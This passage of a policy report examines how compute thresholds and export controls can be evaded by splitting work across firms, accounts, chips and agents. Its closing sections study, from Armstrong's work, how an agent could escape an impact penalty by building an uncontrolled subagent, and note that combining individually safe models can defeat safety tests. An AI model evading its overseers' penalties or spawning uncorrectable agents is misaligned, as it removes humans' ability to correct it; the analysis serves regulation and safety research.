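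The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, under a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on its exports of rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, to match an extension of the truce. Restrictions on named companies continue during the suspension (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026). The rule will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again, which it may well do because the rule has become a bargaining chip in trade talks.

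### Control, and what California adds together

A 50 per cent threshold is easy to apply, but owners can avoid it by staying just below it. The Affiliates Rule does not automatically cover a company whose owner holds 49 per cent, even if that owner chooses most of the board and decides everything the company does. When sellers find a stake below 50 per cent, shared board members or other signs of control, BIS only advises them to be cautious and investigate further.

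A control test can cover such a company. California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. This definition also groups sister companies, which have the same parent. The Affiliates Rule does not group them if only one is listed and neither owns the other.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as control. California's banking law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Financial Code section 1470*, defines an affiliate in almost the same words as SB 53 and refers to another section for the meaning of "control". SB 53 appears not to define the term, so a court might have to decide whether a 49 per cent owner controls a developer. The answer could depend on who owns the rest, because a 49 per cent owner will probably win every vote against thousands of small shareholders but may win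 none against a single rival with 51 per cent.

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold applies to a developer and its affiliates "collectively" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A frontier developer with revenue of $50 million therefore counts as large if its parent earns $600 million. A group can't avoid the duties of a large developer by moving its AI research into a small subsidiary.

The law adds affiliates' revenue together but has no matching provision for their compute. If three subsidiaries of one group take turns training a model and use 4 × 10^25 operations each, the result could be a frontier model without a frontier developer, just as with unrelated firms. The group's revenue matters only once some company in it qualifies as a frontier developer. A court might well find that the parent trained the model through its subsidiaries, but the legislature could remove the doubt with one clause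 that adds affiliates' compute together.

### Work done for somebody else

A customer can hire a contractor to train a model on the contractor's own chips, even if the two have no ties of ownership or control. Any count by owner then attributes the compute to the contractor rather than the customer.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that has another company develop a model for it and then places that model on the EU market is the model's provider. The provider's compute total includes work that contractors do on its behalf, so dividing the job among four contractors doesn't reduce the total.

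BIS adopted a comparable test in November 2026. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, but they had seemed free to rent them in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the export regulations. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter to the Commerce Secretary in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

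The new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing "to or for" restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

The word "for" extends coverage to contractors. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that it covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to that company. Read literally, this is so broad that if a developer in Singapore had one Chinese client among hundreds, all the computing it rents could count as computing for that client.

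BIS also wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to the rule's preamble, quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. Holland & Knight therefore thinks BIS reads "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If the data centre won't or can't provide the information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before the sale.

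The duty continues after delivery, so an operator needs a licence if its data centre later begins providing restricted companies with more than the set amount. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres already doing so have 90 days from the effective date to obtain one.

### Four cases compared

The table applies these tests to four common relationships. "Joined" means the law treats the two companies as one, or counts one company's work as done for the other.

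| Relationship | Ownership of at least 50% (Affiliates Rule, suspended) | Control (SB 53, for revenue) | Work for another (BIS's remote-access rule) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Joined, if the parent is listed and the subsidiary is foreign | Joined | Joined, through the ultimate parent |
| 49% stake | Separate, unless other listed owners hold at least 1% more | Depends on whether the stake brings control | Joined if the owner has control or the company works for it |
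| Contractor training to order | Separate | Separate, unless the customer controls it | Joined |
| Independent firms that pool results | Separate | Separate | Joined only if one trains for another or supplies it with models |

The last row is the hardest for any law to handle, partly because "pooling results" can mean very different things. Suppose four firms use 9 × 10^24 FLOP each. If each trains a model and a provider merges the four, the compute behind all the merged parameters counts under the European guidelines, for a total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the firms exchange only what they learned from their experiments, no model contains more than one firm's training. Each firm still avoids repeating the others' mistakes, but no existing rule adds their compute together, and it is doubtful that one should, since researchers also share what they learned when they publish papers.

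When a consortium develops a model, the European Commission's guidelines usually count the coordinator as the provider, though depending on the case it may be the consortium itself. This rule suits a project such as Covenant-72B, in which strangers contributed the chips but a company organised the training. A fully decentralised run would have no coordinator, so the Commission would have to treat a loose group of participants as one legal actor.

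California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, defined a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so four firms that agreed to train a model in turns could have counted as one developer even if they had no owners in common. The regulator would have had to prove the agreement, for instance from contracts, payments or messages. Four strangers who each fine-tune the latest version of an open model have no such agreement, although their work adds up in the same way.

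### Counting chips, customers and linked data centres

Export controls also have to address buyers who divide the hardware itself. The first American rules, from October 2022, restricted chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with one based on performance density in October 2023. BIS explained that buyers could otherwise get around a limit on each chip by buying a larger number of smaller chips that together would be as powerful as the restricted kind.

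Two formulas define the measure:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The strictest category covers any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and any chip with a performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A chip with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 8. If the manufacturer replaces it with two chips of half the size, each has a performance of 2,400, which is below the main limit, but a density of 8, so both remain in the category. Chips with a performance below 1,600 fall outside it, but a buyer needs many more of them and has to connect them all.

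The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer in most countries receive chips each year with a combined performance of up to 26.9 million without a licence. The White House described this as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Ten customers with one hidden owner could therefore have received about 17,000. Nobody knows how many buyers would have tried this, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

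The remote-access rule that replaced it sets a threshold of 12 million, less than half the old allowance, for the computing that restricted companies can use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS counts the capacity at one data centre or across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, and that a digital link is enough. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its chips across several buildings and running them as a single pool.

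It is less clear how the threshold applies when the customer splits the work. Holland & Knight describes it as applying to computing for restricted "companies", whereas the National Law Review article refers to "a company". If BIS adds up the computing for all restricted customers at a data centre, a Chinese group can't lower the count by renting through five subsidiaries. If BIS counts each customer separately, it would have to trace the five subsidiaries to their common parent and combine their totals to catch this. It is also unclear whether two data centres with different operators count as linked when one customer trains a single model across both, which low-communication methods make possible.

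At the same time, BIS announced a second, proportional test, based on its interpretation of a 2023 control. Chips sent to a foreign data centre need a licence if a restricted company is the exclusive or primary user, meaning it uses more than half of the computing. If two unrelated restricted companies used 40 per cent each, this test would apparently not require a licence, even though together they would use 80 per cent. The 12 million threshold might still apply to them.

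The new threshold does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The Affiliates Rule also does not cover American companies, even if a listed company owns them outright.

### Front companies in court and government papers

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China illegally through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of them owned Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that the group used it as a front to buy the chips, that 400 Nvidia A100s reached China, and that the defendants received more than $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments.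 The defendants were presumed innocent.

In another case, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips over about eight months. U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that the company and its owner received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors accuse two other men in the same investigation of conspiring to evade export controls, and the complaint against one of them alleges that straw buyers and middlemen obtained the chips. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that the authorities seized more than $50 million worth.

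In both cases, a company hid the real customer. The cases suggest that people will use companies with misleading names and false papers to get computing power if the gain is large enough. They aren't evidence that buyers divide orders to stay below a limit, because sending even one such chip to China without a licence is illegal. Prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a government statement summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). That count doesn't show how common the practice is, because it leaves out smugglers who weren't caught.

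Under a rule based on names, regulators have to list each related company, as they did with the Singapore company Megaspeed. BIS put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, together with six related firms. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* identifies them as its parent, three Malaysian subsidiaries, a Thai subsidiary, and a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, listing Megaspeed would also have covered any foreign subsidiary in which it held at least half. The rule would not have covered the parent, or the Alibaba company, whose reported connection was a financial arrangement with one of the subsidiaries and not ownership.

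Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed itself in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. The US government is investigating Megaspeed but has announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

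### Japanese firms below a tax threshold

Tax records offer better evidence of firms dividing to stay small. Japan introduced a 3 per cent value-added tax in 1989. Firms normally paid it on roughly their sales minus their purchases. Firms with sales of up to 500 million yen could use a simpler method, under which the tax office assumed that purchases came to 80 per cent of sales, or 90 per cent for wholesalers. Most small firms thus paid 3 per cent of one fifth of their sales, which is 0.6 per cent of their sales.

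This gave some larger firms a reason to split. For example, a firm with sales of 900 million yen and value added of 360 million owes 10.8 million yen under the normal method. If it divides into two companies with sales of 450 million each, both can use the simpler method, and together they owe 5.4 million.

In *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds* (2009), the economist Kazuki Onji tested whether firms did this by comparing the size distribution of Japanese corporations before and after the tax came in. Onji found that corporations began to cluster just below the 500 million yen threshold. The comparison with earlier years makes it unlikely that the cluster was a permanent feature of Japanese business.

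Large firms incorporating their parts separately would produce this pattern, but so would firms limiting their growth or under-reporting their sales to stay just below a threshold. The size distribution doesn't show who owns the companies. A regulator that saw many developers just below a compute threshold would face the same uncertainty.

The saving in the example is only 0.6 per cent of sales, so if the cluster did come from splitting, a modest benefit was enough to cause it. It is therefore plausible that some AI developers would reorganise to avoid the cost of an audit. The comparison is limited, however, because companies that share a training run have to keep working together, which leaves evidence, while the parts of an ordinary business can often work separately.

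### One customer behind many accounts

An account is even easier to create than a company, so a provider that limits each account's use has to know whether multiple accounts belong to the same customer.

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed this problem for peer-to-peer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Computers in these networks deal with each other directly, often without knowing who runs the others. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

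Douceur showed that giving each identity a demanding calculation to do limits how many false identities a party can present, but doesn't prevent them. A single computer posing as a hundred would have to do a hundred calculations at once. But a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system must admit can still present at least ρ identities, rounded down to a whole number. If the tests don't all take place at the same time, the party can do them one after another and present as many identities as it likes. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because a party with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others.

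Such tests are especially unsuitable for enforcing a compute limit, because the customer a regulator most wants to identify has far more computing power than an ordinary one. If ρ is 1,000, that customer can pass as 1,000 small users.

An AI company or a cloud provider can still identify its customers despite Douceur's result, because it can act as the central authority for its own service. It can do this by checking documents, for example, and some proposals would require cloud providers to do so. But the check has to establish who is behind an account. A company register would confirm that Janford Realtor existed but not show whom it was buying for. One provider's checks also don't show what the same customer is renting from another provider.

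The largest publicly described case concerns the use of a finished model. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It put MiniMax's share at more than 13 million, Moonshot's at more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek's at more than 150,000.

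That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Some accounts were probably much busier than others, but the average is low enough that a limit of, say, 10,000 exchanges per account could have left most of them unaffected. The scale of the activity becomes clear only when someone adds the accounts together. These figures are Anthropic's own claims about competitors, and it has a commercial interest in keeping rivals from copying its models.

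Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Since September 2025 its terms have also excluded companies elsewhere if owners from excluded regions hold more than 50 per cent of them. The American Affiliates Rule uses nearly the same test, but it would also cover an equal joint venture with a listed Chinese company, which Anthropic's terms would not exclude on ownership alone. A provider cannot apply either test to an account opened under a false name until it finds out who is using the account.

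## Dividing a task among many model calls or agents

Most people who send a model large numbers of requests just want a task done, unlike the accounts in Anthropic's complaint, which gathered answers for training other models. They may ask the same question a thousand times and keep the best answer, or give each part of a project to a different agent. They don't train a model, and every model they use can be below every compute threshold. How far this gets around a limit depends on how much training the extra inference can replace and how well the task can be divided.

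### Paying for ability at inference instead of in training

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has about 91 billion parameters. It uses two operations per parameter, or about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, to write each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, which is less than a billionth of the training compute. A user can multiply that by a thousand and still use less than a millionth of the training compute.

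The extra compute can improve the answer in several ways. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or a program can search through many possible continuations, as game-playing systems do. The simplest method is to produce many answers and pick one. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

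A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will produce at least one correct answer in 300 attempts about 95 per cent of the time. Somebody still has to find that answer among hundreds of wrong ones. A programmer can do this with automatic tests and a mathematician with a proof checker, but a business plan is harder to check.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much training compute can be replaced by extra inference compute without loss of performance.

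| Kind of task | Increase in inference per request | Saving in training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks | 10- to 100-fold | About 10-fold |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or easier subtasks | 100- to 1,000-fold | About 100-fold |
| Coding and formal mathematics, where checking is cheap | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

Repeated attempts could replace up to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute when answers are easy to check, but only one when they are hard to check. Techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other, which limits the gains from combining them. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most two to three orders of magnitude.

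Pistillo and Villalobos use the middle row as their general rule, so that two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute. The earlier paper gave this rate only for tasks with a suitable structure. The two estimates aren't independent, since Villalobos worked on both papers and the later one takes its figures from the earlier one.

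If the rule holds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 when it uses a thousand times the normal compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to treat such a model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. In their worked example, they raise inference compute from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP and count this as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

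### What a 2026 measurement adds

The 2023 estimates came mostly from models that answered without long reasoning. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared newer models to examine whether inference could make a cap on training compute useless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers proposed the treaty with the 10^24 cap, supported the work through a fellowship.

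Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens the best models in different ranges of training compute needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The larger models needed 111,300 tokens, while those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders.

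These are counts of tokens, and a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If the developers kept the usual balance between size and data, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters. The smaller models would then have used only about 4.5 times as many operations. On this benchmark, at least, substituting inference for training may take less compute than it appears from the token counts.

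The comparison supports the older estimate for the first tenfold saving in training. It doesn't test whether a second tenfold saving is possible, as Pistillo and Villalobos's rule requires. The models also differ in age and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord gives a similar rate, saying that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. But Ord relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so this is not a separate confirmation.

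Ruiloba Portilla found clear limits to the exchange. In every half-year period, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, which was usually higher for newer models. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, did better at every level of effort. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier benchmark.

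Ruiloba Portilla therefore doubts that inference alone could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27. The plateau matters for anyone starting from a current reasoning model, because its normal answers already include much of the gain that extra inference could still provide in 2023.

### Why limits on training and on single calls miss this spending

Training thresholds don't count the inference that answers a user's question, a gap that Ansari (2026) also points out in *Beyond Training*.

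A limit on each call would miss it too. Suppose a provider allowed at most 10^15 FLOP per call. A thousand ordinary answers from the 10^24 FLOP model would together take 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, 180 times the limit, while each call used less than a fifth of it. A provider could add up the calls under one account, but users can have many accounts or run an open model on their own hardware.

The extra compute needed for each answer deters some uses much more than others. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and another trains with 10^24 but spends a thousand times as much compute on each answer. The second uses 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP less in training and about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP more for each 1,000-token answer, so its total compute stays lower until it has given about 550 million answers. A company with a popular chatbot would quickly pass that number and would do better to train the larger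 model. Somebody with a few thousand hard questions would use far less compute in total with the smaller one.

Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell versions of their models that run cheaply and to keep more capable, more expensive versions for internal use or a few customers. A regulator that looks only at the public version could underestimate what the same model can do.

The price of a given result is also falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a fixed level of performance falls by a median of 73-fold a year. The estimate is unstable, and averaging the same data another way, without an outlying group, gives 27-fold. Even at that rate, the price would fall about 700-fold in two years.

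The proposal to count heavy inference towards the training total would be hard to apply because a developer has to estimate its model's training compute in advance, and it can't know how many answers a customer will generate for one problem. Pistillo and Villalobos point to another difficulty. If inference can replace 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute in coding and mathematics, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could count as one trained with 10^25 or 10^26, and a regulator would have to watch many hundreds of models.

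### How much of a task can run in parallel

Extra inference can also get more work done. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* describes the simple case, in which twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much output. This works when the pieces are independent, such as 10,000 separate documents to translate. In most projects, though, some steps have to wait for the results of others.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible gain in speed. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n agents divide the rest equally, then

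gain in speed = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose a task takes one agent ten hours, and 20 per cent of it must be done in sequence. Four agents need two hours for the sequential part and two for the rest, so they finish 2.5 times faster. Sixteen agents finish 4 times faster, and a hundred finish 4.8 times faster. No number of agents can finish more than five times faster, because the sequential part still takes two hours.

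The law assumes that agents divide the work perfectly and spend no time communicating, so real groups do worse. It also covers only speed, not whether the group can finish. If a rule limited each agent to one hour, eight agents could do the eight parallel hours of this task, and two more could do the sequential part, with the second continuing from the first's notes. The group would finish in about three hours if the notes contained everything the next agent needed, but they often won't, because an agent has to compress a long history of observations into a short message.

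### Experiments with one agent and with groups

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what happens when several agents share work that one agent could do alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025.

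Each benchmark compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the simplest, agents worked in isolation and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a coordinating agent handed out subtasks and checked the results. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. All designs had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so each agent in a group could do less reasoning than an agent working alone.

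A limit on each agent would create a similar situation, because a user who may not give one agent the whole budget would divide it among several. The difference in success is the effect of dividing the budget. The table gives that difference as a relative change, so the gain of 80.8 per cent in finance means a rise in success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent's success | Change with a coordinator | Change with isolated agents |
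| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work, such as system administration | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
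| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Groups that debated did best at web research, with a gain of 9.2 per cent, and at office tasks, with a gain of 5.6 per cent. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied so much that this average is of little use for predicting performance on any particular task.

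The transcripts show why the two extremes occurred. In finance, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and examined the business's operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through these sources one at a time and ran out of budget before covering them properly. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. When a group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, only the crafting agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up the budget.

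Kim and colleagues also found that groups of agents rarely helped once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. A group is therefore most likely to outperform a single agent on tasks where the single agent scores low. An evaluator who tested only one agent on the finance tasks would have recorded a 35 per cent success rate, while a group with the same budget reached 63 per cent.

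The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are less certain because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each. A success rate for one model and design could be wrong by about 20 percentage points. They also derived a formula from their data that chose the best design for 87 per cent of held-out combinations, but those combinations came from the same six benchmarks. The formula was much worse at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task.

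Someone evading a limit might also use more tokens than these experiments allowed. If the rule limits each agent and not the total, the user can give every agent the full allowance. This would probably reduce losses from agents running out of tokens, but it wouldn't make the steps of a sequential task independent.

### Coordination costs and accumulating errors

A larger group has to communicate more. A single agent in the experiments took an average of 7.2 turns to finish a task, a group with a coordinator took 27.7, and a hybrid group took 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

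turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

to the averages. The exponent means that turns grow faster than the number of agents, and in a large group doubling the number more than triples the turns. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but Kim and colleagues fitted it to groups of at most four.

In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and got worse beyond that. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents when they debated as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point in software development. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and in larger groups coordination increasingly outweighed the benefit of dividing the work. Both results come from particular ways of organising a group, and a group that rarely needs to communicate could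 be much larger.

Errors are the other drawback. If a task has ten steps, each done correctly 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.95^10, or 60 per cent. If a checker catches and corrects half the mistakes, the chance rises to 78 per cent. The same calculation applies to an agent working alone, but dividing the work adds handovers at which one agent can misunderstand another.

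Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the transcripts, how much extra work came from errors and failed coordination, not how many more wrong answers the groups gave. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Groups with some form of checking made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent.

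A user can therefore control errors by adding checks, just as repeated sampling depends on an easy test of each answer. Checks work best in finance and programming, where a figure is right or wrong and code passes or fails its tests. They work poorly when nobody can tell until the end whether an early step was sound.

### What a test of one model leaves out

Capability tests usually examine a single model or agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that such tests could miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system able to do any task that people routinely do. They think general ability might first appear in a "patchwork AGI", a network of narrower agents, none of which has that ability alone.

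In the paper's example, one agent coordinates work on a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The coordinator then assembles the report, which none of the agents could have produced alone.

The argument for expecting such networks is mainly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents and connect them. Common technical standards let agents find each other's services and exchange data. Groups of software agents also have advantages over human organisations, because their members communicate quickly, can be copies of one model, and can all report directly to a single coordinator. A better method of distributing tasks could then make an existing network much more capable without anyone changing its models or training a new one.

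The financial report is weaker evidence about model-level tests than it first appears. Its agents differ mostly in their tools, and a developer can give a single agent a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code. The experiments of Kim and colleagues are more convincing. Their single agent had the same tools as the groups, so the large gain they found in finance came from dividing the work.

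In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned, a lawyer writing for the firm Fenwick, describes an older case in which different models receive each other's answers before writing their own. Six openly available models combined in this way scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, at a lower cost, although each had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. It is unclear whether any compute threshold would apply to the combination. However, AlpacaEval measures which answers a judge prefers, which is weak evidence of dangerous abilities.

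Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models. In 13 mixed groups doing web research, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups using only the stronger model. Debating groups gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. This counts against the idea that variety alone makes a group more capable. But these groups mixed general models of different strength, so the result doesn't refute Tomašev and colleagues, whose networks consist of specialists with different skills.

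The difficulty of coordination is a more serious objection, and Tomašev and colleagues accept part of it. They expect networks to remain sparse while connecting and deploying agents is expensive, which would delay any general ability. If common standards make this cheap, they think networks could grow faster than the means to oversee them. But standards only make it easier for agents to connect. They don't remove the sequential steps that made groups of agents do so poorly at PlanCraft, and general ability would have to include doing long tasks of that kind.

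A group of models can defeat a safety test without general ability. Researchers have shown that people can complete harmful tasks by combining models that were each judged safe on their own. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a gap between checking each agent and being sure the whole system is safe.

Evaluators can narrow the gap by testing groups as well as single models, using tasks that divide well and budgets as large as a determined user might afford. They can't test every group, because fifty models can form nearly 16 million groups of six, even before counting the different roles and tools each member could have. An evaluator could focus on groups of the strongest models and rely more on single-agent results for strictly sequential tasks, where groups have so far done worse.

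Tomašev and colleagues also suggest monitoring networks while they are in use. An overseer would look for groups of agents that regularly solve tasks across many fields that no member can solve alone, and for clusters that keep exchanging large amounts of data. They concede that there may be no clear moment at which a network becomes generally capable, so the rate of improvement might be more informative than any fixed limit. This monitoring would need records of the traffic between agents belonging to different companies, which no single developer or cloud provider has.

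## Limits that apply to a whole group of agents

A person who divides a task among agents decides how many to start, but many agents can also start others. If a limit applies to each agent separately, every new agent gets its own full allowance. Researchers studying how to control very capable agents found this problem in theoretical models years before companies were running thousands of agents.

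### How a second agent escapes the first one's limit

One idea for keeping a capable agent safe is an impact measure, which penalises the agent for changing the world too much or gaining too much power over it. The agent then maximises

reward for its task − weight × impact penalty

In the version called attainable utility preservation, the penalty depends on how well the agent could pursue some other goal if it switched. An agent that becomes able to do many other things is penalized even if it never does them.

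Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes how an agent could avoid this penalty by building a second agent. A robot on a grid earns a reward if any robot reaches a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red one. Suppose every turn of delay makes reaching a button worth 10 per cent less.

1. The robot starts eight squares from the red button, so its power to reach it is 0.9^8, or 0.43.
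2. The shortest way to the blue button passes right beside the red one. There the robot's power would rise to 0.9, and it would pay a penalty of 0.47 times the weight. If the weight is high, it does better to take a much longer route that never comes within eight squares of the red button.
3. The robot instead builds a second robot and sends it along the short route while staying where it is.
4. When the second robot is beside the red button, the first is still eight squares away. Its power is still 0.43, so it pays no penalty, and it gets its reward when the second robot reaches the blue button.

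This works only if the first robot can't give the second one orders. If it could send the second robot to the red button, its own power would be 0.9 wherever it stood. The penalty therefore encourages an agent to create another agent that it doesn't control.

The second robot's freedom depends on the baseline, the imagined situation that the penalty compares with the real one. If the baseline is a world in which the first robot never did anything, the second can pass close to the red button but can't press it without causing a penalty, because the first robot could then achieve the other goal just by waiting. Some versions instead use what would have happened if the first robot had done nothing on its latest turn. The first robot can then build the second, do nothing from then on, and never incur another penalty, whatever the second one does.

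### Whether a penalty can cover both agents

A programmer could try to include the second robot's power in the penalty, but would first have to define what counts as a second agent. Armstrong points out that the second agent could be a simple machine that only moves straight ahead, or even a boulder the first robot has set rolling. It makes no sense to ask how quickly a boulder could reach the red button if it tried. It is also hard to say how a boulder that can't turn because of its momentum differs from a robot that can't turn because of its program.

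The penalty could instead apply to changes in the world, whichever agent causes them. The first agent then can't evade the penalty by acting through a second one, provided that the baseline is a world in which the first agent never acted. But this penalty doesn't stop an agent from gathering power that it hasn't yet used. The turn-by-turn baseline causes only part of the problem, though one reader of Armstrong's earlier posts suspected that it caused all of it. Penalties on an agent's growing power still mostly fail when the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted.

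Armstrong also concludes that the robot doesn't need a second agent to evade the penalty. If it could lock its own steering so it could only walk straight ahead, it could pass the red button without gaining the power to press it. So counting every agent's power would not fully fix this kind of penalty. The examples are small, and Armstrong worked out the second robot's program by hand. A penalty based on many goals at once would be harder to evade, though Armstrong expects that a highly intelligent agent could still do it.

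A compute cap avoids part of the difficulty because it applies to what agents use rather than what they could do. A regulator can add a child agent's operations to its parent's without working out what the child might have done instead, and an agent gains nothing by restricting itself. But the regulator still has to know which agents belong to the same group.

### Agents that must not create uncorrectable ones

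An older requirement covers the agents that an agent creates. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible agent should create new agents only if they are corrigible too, because otherwise its programmers could shut it down and leave its creations running.

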